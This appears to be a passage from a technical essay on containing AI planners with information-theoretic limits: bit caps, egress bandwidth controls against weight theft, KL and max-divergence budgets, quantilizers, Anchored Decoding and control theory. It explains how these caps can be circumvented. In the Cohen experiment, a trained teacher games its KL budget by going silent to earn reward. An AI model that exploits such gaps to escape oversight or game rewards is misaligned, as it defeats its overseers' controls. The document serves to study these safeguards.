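Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this by changing the reward instead of limiting bits. Occasionally, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it has no reason to influence them. In a small experiment, a neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per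 cent of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. If the oracle's reward had depended on the accuracy of published forecasts, its best forecast would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, which was accurate only when nobody read it.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle does little to make it safe. It adds a case in which an AI gives honest advice to someone who appears to be defending against an attacker. The advice is so informative that the defender can sabotage the attacker. The two have then swapped roles, and it is unclear whom the AI should help next.

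### When a reader acts on the message

Suppose a technician texts the planner to ask whether a solvent bottle is sealed. The planner answers "yes", which takes one bit, and the technician switches on a hot plate. If the answer is wrong, the vapour may catch fire. The message would have triggered the fire, but almost all the energy would come from the mains supply and the 20 million joules stored in the solvent. The size of the fire therefore does not depend on the number of bits in the message.

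Experiments on persuasion show how much a fixed choice between texts can do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models. Each model tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

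Some participants instead read a single 200-word text. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by 2.94 points more than its text did, an increase of 41 per cent, so the text alone must have moved them by about 7 points. In an ordinary computer file, 200 words take up about 10,000 bits. But if an organization has already approved two such texts, one for a proposal and one against it, a planner can choose which to send by emitting one bit. That bit could move the average reader's opinion by several points in either direction, and sending the same text to a million readers would require no more bits from the planner.

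Content mattered at least as much as quantity. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, but with different training after the initial stage, moved opinions by 8.62 and 11.76 points. In another test, a second program picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Picking one of 12 takes only about 3.6 bits, but it increased the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9. But each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so a tight limit on length would probably weaken a persuader, though not nearly in proportion.

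A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original change. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is worrying if a planner learns to choose messages by how readers respond.

These figures are averages for political opinions, and a changed opinion isn't a harm in itself. Later experiments measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had a persuasive conversation about a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than a control group. The effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so we can't use the 7-point change in opinion to estimate how many readers would act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that AI was better than professional canvassers at getting people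 to donate real money to charity.

The counting bound still holds when people act on messages, provided that the trials included real readers and lasted long enough to observe what they did. But it limits the probability of harm, not its size. The downstream effects of energy grow with the amount put in, at least until the input reaches a trigger. With a human reader, one bit may be enough to cause the largest possible harm, and the only lower cap is a ban on all output.

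Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule works better when the harm depends on detail that the reader lacks and can't easily get. A wrong "yes" needs only one bit, but a long, unpublished technical document may need hundreds of thousands. The rule would therefore stop an oracle from sending the document, but not from giving the wrong answer.

### A theft that takes trillions of bits

A cap on bits is best suited to harms like the theft of an AI model. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a thief has to copy a very large number of them. The AI company Anthropic uses this fact to protect its models. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure computers that hold the weights. If unusual traffic suggests a theft in progress, security systems can block it.

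The bound is a simple division. If the weights contain S bits and the cap lets out R bits per second, then copying them takes at least S/R seconds. For scale, the public model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, that makes about 6.5 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second could transfer them in 11 minutes, but a cap of one million bits per second would stretch this to 75 days. If the security team can be sure of noticing a theft within ten days, any cap below 7.5 million bits per second is low enough. (These figures are only an illustration, since Anthropic's report gives neither the size of its models nor its limits.)

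The calculation doesn't depend on how the thief got in, which account was compromised or what software was running. Anthropic likewise says its long-term aim is to set rates so low that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly. The harm and the cap are both measured in bits, so the designer needs only a lower estimate of how much data would make a usable copy.

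The cap also leaves room for useful work, at least on a modest scale. A million 200-word answers per day come to about 10 billion bits, and a full copy is more than 600 times as large. The ratio would be smaller for a busier service.

Anthropic calls the controls preliminary and describes them as more experimental than most of the 100 or so other measures it introduced at the same time. It expected the protection to improve as it lowered the limits. It also reports that imposing the limits forced it to find out how data were leaving its systems, a benefit unrelated to the bound. The wider security programme was meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and insiders with little access to the weights, but not the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

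Limits on bits per second have a longer history in computer security. In 1985, the United States Department of Defense issued criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book (available in the collection *The Rainbow Books*). One section covers covert channels, which are ways for a program to pass on information in violation of the system's security policy. For example, a program with access to secrets could vary its speed so that another program could read a message in the delays.

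The Orange Book treats more than 100 bits per second as a high rate for such a channel, and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It recommends that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. It considers 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it made little sense to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. It accepts the slowest channels because removing them could be expensive and could slow the machine down for its legitimate users.

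None of those reasons accounts for the size of the secret, which determines how long it takes to leak at a given rate. At one bit per second, copying a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200,000 years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

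## Can a planner be limited by how far it departs from a trusted baseline?

The counting bound treats all 2ᵇ messages alike, so a routine text about the vials counts the same as an order to heat the solvent. A laboratory usually knows more than how many messages are possible, and may have years of records of what its technicians write and do, very little of which hurt anyone. Such records can supply a baseline, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions or outputs. The designer then caps how far the planner's choices depart from the baseline, instead of how much it sends.

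Let Q(x) be the probability that the baseline gives to output x, and P(x) the probability that the planner gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of P/Q over the planner's own choices:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The max-divergence uses the largest ratio instead of an average:

D∞(P‖Q) = log( the largest value of P(x)/Q(x) ).

Both measures are in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose the baseline sends an urgent text 1 per cent of the time and the planner sends one half the time. The largest ratio is 50, so the max-divergence is 5.6 bits, while the KL divergence is 2.3 bits. Both measures are zero if the planner follows the baseline exactly, and infinite if it sometimes does something the baseline never does. The counting bound is the special case of a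 uniform baseline over 2ᵇ messages, where no ratio can exceed 2ᵇ.

### Sampling from the best part of the baseline

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives the simplest planner of this kind. A quantilizer works in three steps:

1. It ranks the possible actions by how well they score on its goal.
2. It keeps the best ones, stopping when their baseline probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q.
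3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

Each action that survives the second step has probability P(a) = Q(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. (If the last action would overshoot q, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) Now let c(a) be the expected cost of action a, where the cost is any quantity that is never negative. Since P(a) never exceeds Q(a)/q,

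expected cost = Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ Q(a)c(a).

The planner's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what c is, so c can include burns from the vapour that the world model omits. If one baseline plan in a million causes a fire, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. A planner that always picks the best-scoring plan has no such limit.

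The proof assumes that c(a) is the same whether the planner or the baseline chooses the action. If the planner can detect the vapour and the baseline can't, the planner could switch on the hot plate only on the dangerous days, which would raise c(a) for that action. The baseline therefore has to take account of whatever the planner observes. The factor 1/q also applies only to a single choice, and these factors can multiply over a series of choices.

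No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than a quantilizer. To keep expected harm within 1/q times its baseline value, however harm is distributed across actions, a rule must keep each action's probability P(a) at or below Q(a)/q, where Q(a) is its baseline probability, because all the harm might come from that one action. A quantilizer maximizes expected score within these limits because it gives each action the most probability allowed, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities sum to 1.

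How useful this is depends on how good the best baseline actions are. Suppose that the technicians' plans take an average of 120 minutes to dry the vials, and that the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Sampling from the best 1 per cent gives an average of 67 minutes. Sampling from the best millionth gives about 21 minutes, but raises the guaranteed limit on expected cost from a hundred times the baseline's to a million times. More than half of the reduction in time comes with the first factor of a hundred, which is encouraging for modest goals. No value of q lets the planner choose a plan that no technician would ever think of.

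### Divergence cannot grow downstream

A cap on divergence limits the planner's outputs, and the general argument needs a law under which this also limits outcomes. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, stated one in *Bits of Optimization Can Only Be Lost Over A Distance* (2022). It is a version of the data-processing inequality from information theory.

Let y be anything downstream of the output x, such as the number of people hurt by the end of the week. Let W(y|x) be the probability that x leads to y, averaged over the vapour, the technician's mood and every other omitted variable. W is the same whether the planner or the baseline produced x. The proof calculates the divergence between the planner's and the baseline's distributions over the pair (x, y) in two ways.

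- Starting from x, the ratio of the two joint probabilities is P(x)W(y|x) divided by Q(x)W(y|x). W cancels, so the divergence of the pair equals the divergence of x alone.
- Starting from y, the divergence of the pair equals the divergence of y plus the average divergence of x once y is known.

The last term can't be negative, because no KL divergence is. (This follows from log t ≤ t − 1 for natural logarithms.) Therefore

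divergence of y ≤ divergence of x.

The same holds for max-divergence. If P(x) ≤ r·Q(x) for every x, then multiplying by W(y|x) and summing over x shows that no outcome is more than r times as likely as it is under the baseline.

Triggers don't defeat this law, which gives it an advantage over the energy balance. If the planner makes a spark only slightly more often than the baseline does, it causes a fire only slightly more often too. Chaotic weather amplifies small pushes, but it doesn't amplify the divergence. Applying the law also doesn't require listing the stores of energy or estimating W.

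*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes containing an AI by letting an untrusted policy act only while its KL divergence from a trusted policy stays under a cap. Suppose a planner must choose which of two drugs a laboratory will make, and the trusted policy would pick each half the time. Picking either drug with certainty gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which a cap of one nat permits whatever the drugs do. If one of them is deadly, the cap has at most let the risk double, because the trusted policy would have made that drug half the time. Now suppose the planner can specify any molecule, and the trusted policy would specify a certain poison once in a billion times. Choosing that poison with certainty gives a divergence of 20.7 nats, which the cap rules out. The planner can therefore choose freely between options that the trusted policy often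 picks, but it can't reliably produce an outcome that the trusted policy makes very rare.

### Everything depends on the reference

The size of a planner's divergence depends on the baseline distribution the designer compares it with, whereas the energy an arm delivers does not. A planner that always sends one particular 160-character text has the same effects whichever baseline is used, but its divergence varies. If the baseline is a uniform distribution over all such texts, the divergence is 1,120 bits. If the baseline already sends that text half the time, the divergence is one bit. If the baseline is a planner that stays switched off, sending any text gives an infinite divergence.

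Wentworth's theorem holds for each of these baselines, but it guarantees only that the planner's outcomes stay close to the baseline's. Somebody still has to show that the baseline's outcomes are safe. If the technicians regularly leave solvent open beside the hot plate, a planner can do the same without diverging from the baseline. The baseline also has to include the useful behaviour, or the cap on divergence will exclude it.

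Using a trusted baseline changes the modelling problem but does not remove it. The designer has to find a source of actions with a good record, which is often easier than describing how the bench responds to every action. The record can be good for reasons nobody understands, including caution about hazards that nobody wrote down. However, a million safe actions provide little evidence about events that the baseline produces once in a billion actions, and a strong planner might make those events common.

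### One nat and a rare disaster

KL divergence is a poor measure for such events because it takes an average. Suppose that a disaster has probability ε = 10⁻⁹ under the baseline, and let p be its probability under the planner. By Wentworth's theorem, the divergence between "disaster" and "no disaster" can't exceed the planner's total. With a cap of one nat,

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ 1.

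The largest p that satisfies this is 0.059. A planner can therefore cause the disaster about 6 per cent of the time, 59 million times as often as the baseline, and stay within its cap by following the baseline otherwise. The log ratio is 17.9 nats when the disaster happens, but that value has a weight of only 6 per cent in the average.

With a max-divergence limit of one nat, the probability of the same disaster could rise by at most a factor of e, from 1 in a billion to 2.7 in a billion. A quantilizer is safe in this stronger sense. Each action it keeps is 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so its KL divergence and max-divergence are both log(1/q).

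For larger budgets, the first inequality gives a convenient rule. If K is the cap in nats, then

p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

If the baseline produces an event with probability ε, a cap of K nats no longer limits that event once K reaches ln(1/ε), because a planner could then make it certain. A cap of 20 nats therefore gives no protection against any event that the baseline produces with probability above e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

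### When the baseline is an imitation

Developers already use KL divergence this way. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, they usually add a penalty for departing from the original model. That model learned by predicting human text, so it imitates people rather than recording what they do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference affects how reliably the penalty constrains the trained model.

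Suppose a careful technician never heats a plate beside an open bottle, but an imitator trained on the technician's records gives this action a probability of 0.1 per cent, because a limited set of records can't rule it out. The imitator is still very accurate, since the divergence from the technician to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A planner that follows the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the technician, because it sometimes does what the technician never would. So keeping a planner close to an accurate imitator doesn't guarantee that its divergence from the technician is small.

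Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the technician's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any such hypothesis can be altered so that it makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first power cut during a snowstorm, and predicts reward-maximizing behaviour from then on. If the change adds 30 bits to the program, the altered hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. Both fit the records equally well until the event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. When the event occurs, the imitator still assigns about that share of its probability to the reward-maximizing behaviour. A planner can therefore switch to that behaviour while departing from the imitator by about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however safe the technician's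 record is.

More data helps very slowly. It makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Using max-divergence would not solve the problem either, because the problem comes from the baseline. In the argument, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻³⁰ times the probability that the planner gives it, so the largest ratio is also within 30 bits.

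They then tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and a program trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. Mixtral also served as the baseline. The teacher had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

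The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half marks, and mutual silence earns this repeatedly. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing it used very little more. With a budget of 10 nats, the planner can guarantee any behaviour that the baseline produces once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent when a student says "I didn't want to bother you." In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model above the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time and above the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent.

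In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the budget per token was lower. A designer should therefore look at the total budget rather than the rate per token. The experiment is small, with three usable runs at each budget, and the bad behaviour was mild, since a teacher who doesn't reply is at worst rude. It also doesn't show that reward-maximizing plans are generally simple, which the theorem requires. But the planner did use a modest budget to push an imitative baseline into a state where bad behaviour used almost none of that budget.

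Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses put the chance that the technician heats the plate at 5 per cent, 1 per cent and zero, the imitator uses zero. Its probabilities then add up to less than one, and it uses the remainder to ask a person for help. The designer can set the probability that the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones. When it is, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the technician does, so a planner that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the technician. The imitator needs less help over time, but nobody knows how to compute one in practice, and Cohen and colleagues could not test one.

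### Heavy tails

Even with a perfect baseline, a small KL divergence from it can allow an unlimited change in the average of some quantity. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with heavy tails, where the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

The construction moves a small probability c/t onto values above t. This raises the average by about c or more, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) times the logarithm of how much more likely those values have become. Suppose the chance of a value above t is 1/t² under the baseline, and let c be 10.

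- With t = 1,000, the planner raises the chance of such a value from one in a million to 1 per cent, for 0.08 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, it raises the chance from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, for 0.00015 nats.

In both cases the average rises by at least 10. The planner can get the same increase with as little divergence as it likes by going further into the tail. If the chance were e⁻ᵗ instead, which isn't heavy-tailed, both changes would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

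Kwa and colleagues apply this to a reward that equals true usefulness plus an error. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn an enormous reward with almost no divergence from the baseline but are no more useful than it. If the error has light tails and is independent of usefulness, they prove that loosening the KL penalty enough achieves any desired level of usefulness, although they think independence probably fails in practice.

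If harm under the baseline is heavy-tailed, so that rare accidents can be arbitrarily large, a KL cap does not limit the planner's expected harm. Taylor's bound does, provided the baseline's expected harm is finite, because it caps the ratio of the planner's probability to the baseline's for every action.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two actual reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a version of Llama, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Using the best string from the search 1 per cent of the time would have meant a departure of 13 nats from the baseline and raised the average reward by only 0.026. So heavy tails probably don't explain the failures of those models, but these results are not evidence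 about whether fires or epidemics have heavy tails.

Between KL divergence and max-divergence lies a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes max-divergence. With α = 2, one nat lets the one-in-a-billion disaster rise to about 4 in 100,000, far below the 6 per cent that KL allows. It also limits averages. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the planner's expected cost is at most

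√( e^(D₂) · Σ Q(x)c(x)² ),

so it stays finite whenever the baseline's average squared cost is finite.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) develop this into a remedy for Kwa and colleagues' problem. They show that a Rényi penalty keeps the reward finite when its tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. With θ below 1, this includes tails heavier than any exponential. They ran experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token strings chosen to fool the reward model. In these experiments, higher orders of Rényi penalty limited extreme rewards better than KL did, and kept the reward more closely in line with a better measure of quality. Their tail condition excludes power laws, such as the 1/t² example, and the sizes of many natural disasters roughly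 follow power laws. For those tails, a designer would want a high order or max-divergence itself.

### Anchored Decoding

The most complete working system of this kind limits copyright infringement. A language model that has memorized a novel may reproduce pages of it, but a model that has never seen the novel almost certainly won't. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a capable "risky" model with a weaker "safe" one trained only on openly licensed or public-domain text. The safe model is the baseline, and the risky model needs no further training.

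The user sets a budget of k per token, which gives a total of K = kT for a text of at most T tokens. The program then works as follows:

1. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token of the user's prompt. It takes the five tokens that the risky model favours most strongly over the safe one, and averages the logarithms of their ratios. This average is the prefix debt, which is high if the risky model seems to have memorized the passage.
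2. At each step, it calculates an allowance: k times the number of tokens so far, including the next one, minus the debt and minus the divergence already used. If the result is negative, the allowance is zero.
3. Among all distributions for the next token whose KL divergence from the safe model is within the allowance, it finds the one closest to the risky model.
4. It samples a token from that distribution, adds the divergence to the running total and repeats.

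The solution to the third step is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities,

P ∝ (safe)^(1−β) · (risky)^β,

where β lies between 0 and 1 and the program finds it numerically. With no allowance, β is 0 and the token comes from the safe model. If the risky model is already within the allowance, β is 1.

Suppose the next word of a memorized sentence has a 98 per cent probability under the risky model and 1 per cent under the safe one. Following the risky model would take 4.4 nats of divergence from the safe one. With an allowance of one nat, the word's probability drops to about 36 per cent. For ten such words in a row, each with the same allowance, the chance of reproducing all ten is about 3 in 100,000, compared with 82 per cent for the risky model.

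Unused allowance carries over, so the program can use less on easy words and more on a surprising one. Each step uses at most what is left, so the running total never exceeds K. Because the KL divergences of successive steps add up to the divergence of the whole text, the text stays within K of the safe model. This meets a standard for copyright protection that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023.

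He and colleagues tested three risky models, pairing each with the same two safe ones. The safe models were TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained on 169.5 billion tokens, and Comma 7B, which already existed. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B divide text into the same tokens, so for the other five pairs the program works byte by byte, for up to 800 bytes.

To measure copying, the models continued excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, and the continuations were scored on six measures of overlap with the originals. The copying gap is the difference between the risky and safe models' scores. For factuality, the models wrote biographies, which were scored by the share of claims that web searches supported. A language model graded the fluency of the novel continuations from 1 to 5. The table shows the best scores for settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the copying gap, and the scores for TokenSwap,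 an earlier method that takes only the probabilities of common words from the safer model.

| Safe and risky model | Anchored Decoding: factuality / fluency | TokenSwap: factuality / fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 / 4.02 | 0.44 / 3.77 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 / 4.23 | 0.49 / 3.90 |
| TinyComma 1.8B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 / 4.27 | 0.37 / 3.80 |
| Comma 7B, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.49 / 4.30 | 0.42 / 3.98 |
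| TinyComma 1.8B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 / 4.43 | 0.47 / 3.75 |
| Comma 7B, Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 / 4.46 | closed less than 75% |

TinyComma alone scores 0.09 for factuality and 3.0 for fluency, so the first pair keeps essentially all of Llama's quality while removing most of its copying. This pair generated text only about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone. At a tighter setting of 1.5 per token, the combination solved 49 per cent of the programming problems in a test set, compared with 51 per cent for Llama and 2 per cent for TinyComma. These results are excellent by the ordinary standards of the field.

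### What the budget guarantees

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. In the variant of the method that caps max-divergence, a budget of k nats limits each token's probability to eᵏ times its safe probability. For the first pair, He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, over 200 tokens. The next table gives some of their results. The share of the copying gap closed is an average over the six measures.

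| Budget per token (nats) | Total budget (nats) | Copying gap closed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 100% | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 0.5 | 100 | over 99% | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1.5 | 300 | over 99% | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 0.53 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3% | 0.54 | 4.05 |

The headline scores of 0.53 and 4.02 match the row for 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats for a 200-token passage. With that budget, the program can produce with certainty any passage to which the safe model gives a probability above e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴. A passage falls outside the budget only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is below e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. Much ordinary prose is more predictable than that, even to a small model. The theorem therefore permits word-for-word copying, although such copying was uncommon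 in the experiment.

Even the smallest total, 20 nats, gives no protection against events with a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁹ under the safe model, but it does limit the copying of long passages. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 5 per cent, it gives the whole passage a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the rule for large budgets keeps the combined model's chance of reproducing it below 4 per cent. A short harmful message can stay within the budget. TinyComma might well answer "yes" when asked whether a bottle is sealed, so no budget in the table would stop a planner from always answering "yes". At 20 nats, the combined model is also barely more factual than TinyComma alone.

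Measured copying falls anyway because He and colleagues found that it tends to start near the beginning of a text, when the program has accumulated little allowance and the prefix debt reduces it further. With a debt of 8 nats and a budget of 5 per token, the first token comes entirely from the safe model and the second has an allowance of only 2 nats. Once the text has departed from the novel's wording, the risky model is much less likely to return to it. When they gave the first pair the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, budgets of up to 10 nats per token produced new continuations, while 15 nats produced the same text as Llama alone, beginning with the novel's next words.

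This is good evidence about a model that copies by default, but weaker evidence about a planner that has learned to work around the cap, because nobody trained Llama to use its allowance for copying. Cohen and colleagues did train their teacher under a cap, and a departure of only 20 nats was enough for it to stop talking.

A tight budget also suppresses rare facts, because a small model has learned few of them and the program can't distinguish an unusual truth from a memorized sentence. In a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the combined model gave her birthplace as Los Angeles at 0.5 nats per token and Seoul at 1 nat. He and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as safe models improve. Their max-divergence variant gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factuality. It would also give a much stronger guarantee for rare events, but only with a small total budget,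 since even 20 nats of max-divergence lets an event become 485 million times as likely.

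## Does limiting what the planner can observe limit what it can do?

A quantilizer loses its guarantee if it can detect the vapour but its baseline can't, because it can then save a risky plan for days when the solvent is open. A designer could respond by limiting what the planner observes, whereas the caps discussed so far limit what leaves it.

### One bit observed, one bit of uncertainty removed

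Suppose a carousel on the bench has four positions and holds one vial, which is equally likely to be in any of them. The planner has to bring the vial to the front by turning the carousel zero, one, two or three quarter turns. The uncertainty about the vial's position X is its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is 2 bits for four equally likely positions.

- If the planner observes nothing, the vial is still equally likely to be anywhere after any turn, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain.
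- If a sensor shows which half of the carousel holds the vial, the planner can always bring that half to the front. This leaves 1 bit.
- If a camera shows the exact position, the vial always ends up at the front, and no uncertainty remains.

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that no controller can do better than this exchange of one bit for one bit, apart from what it could achieve without observing. Let X be the state beforehand, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice of action. If ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) is the fall in uncertainty, then

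ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C).

The last term is the mutual information, H(X) − H(X|C), which measures how much the choice of action reveals about the state. It is zero for a blind controller, one that acts without observing. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction in entropy a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. For the carousel, ΔH_blind is zero because turning only rearranges the possible states.

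A longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. On the occasions when the controller picks a particular action c, it does exactly what a blind controller that always picks c would do, so H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). Combining the last two inequalities and subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem.

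The bound also covers unreliable sensors. If a system is equally likely to be in either of two states, and a sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time, the sensor supplies half a bit of information. A controller that can only flip the state or leave it alone can then remove half a bit of uncertainty.

A blind controller can sometimes still reduce uncertainty. If the vial sits on a rail instead of a carousel, the arm can sweep along the rail and push the vial against the far stop, wherever the vial started. This removes 2 bits of uncertainty about its position without any sensor. Touchette and Lloyd compare blind control to a hand brake, which works without measuring the car's speed.

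In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a related limit, the law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the variety of disturbances it faces. If the planner can turn the carousel only by zero or two quarter turns, it can bring the vial to the front only half the time, even with a perfect camera. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem contains a version of this law, because a choice among n actions can carry at most log₂ n bits of information about the state, so the number of available actions limits how much observation can help.

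Ashby and Roger Conant later studied a regulator that receives input from a system and is meant to make an output as predictable as possible. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends their result to regulators with imperfect information about their surroundings.

### What ignorance rules out

The theorem gives reason to hope that a planner cannot steer a variable it has no information about. If so, a designer could protect the omitted variables by leaving out the sensors that would reveal them.

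The inference works well for chaotic systems. In the one-variable example given earlier, small deviations from x* grow by a factor of about 1.9 at each step. To hold the system near x*, any controller, however intelligent, has to gather at least log₂ 1.9, or about 0.9, bits per step.

But a blind planner can still do harm. A planner with no vapour sensor can run the hot plate at full power to dry the vials, and any vapour present will ignite. The planner hasn't steered the vapour, and the theorem doesn't limit such accidents. Limiting observation can at best stop a planner from choosing when to act or what to target.

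### Fifty bits that control a million

The inference fails even as a limit on deliberate steering if the surroundings contain a lock. Suppose the laboratory's building controls accept any command that begins with the right 50-bit password, and copy the next million bits into the settings of the valves, fans and doors. A planner that has to guess the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of being right, but if it knows the password, it can choose any of 2^1,000,000 settings. Knowing 50 bits therefore gives the planner a million bits of choice, and a larger control system would give it more.

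This doesn't contradict the theorem, because removing uncertainty differs from choosing among outcomes. Suppose all the settings are known to start at zero. There is no uncertainty about them to remove, but the planner can still change them to any values. Touchette and Lloyd measure this separately, as the number of bits of the final state that the controller's choice determines, given the starting state. Their theorem doesn't bound that number by the information gathered.

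If the settings start out random, overwriting them with a fixed message removes a million bits of uncertainty. But ΔH_blind is then at least a million bits too. It allows for any starting distribution, including one where the password is always the same, and a blind planner that always sent that password would remove the same million bits.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, uses a small game to show how unevenly information can help when there is a lock to open. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five bits, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible, and may see some of the computer's bits before entering a string. The table assumes that the player copies those bits and enters 1 for each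 of the rest.

| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Uncertainty left in the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 1 in 16 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | certain | 0 |

Seeing the first bit removes less than a tenth of a bit of uncertainty, and seeing the last removes 2.83 bits. The theorem still holds because it limits only the total reduction. Here ΔH_blind is 1 bit, so a player who sees all five bits could remove at most 6 bits of uncertainty, and actually removes 5.

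Locks are common in a world that people have built, since bank accounts and computer systems all have them. Some facts about nature work similarly. A few words are enough to say that iron helps nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia, but much of the world's fertilizer production depends on that fact. In each case the planner also has to know how the mechanism works. A planner that had the password but didn't know which bits control the gas valve could do little more than scramble the settings.

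### A bound that survives locks

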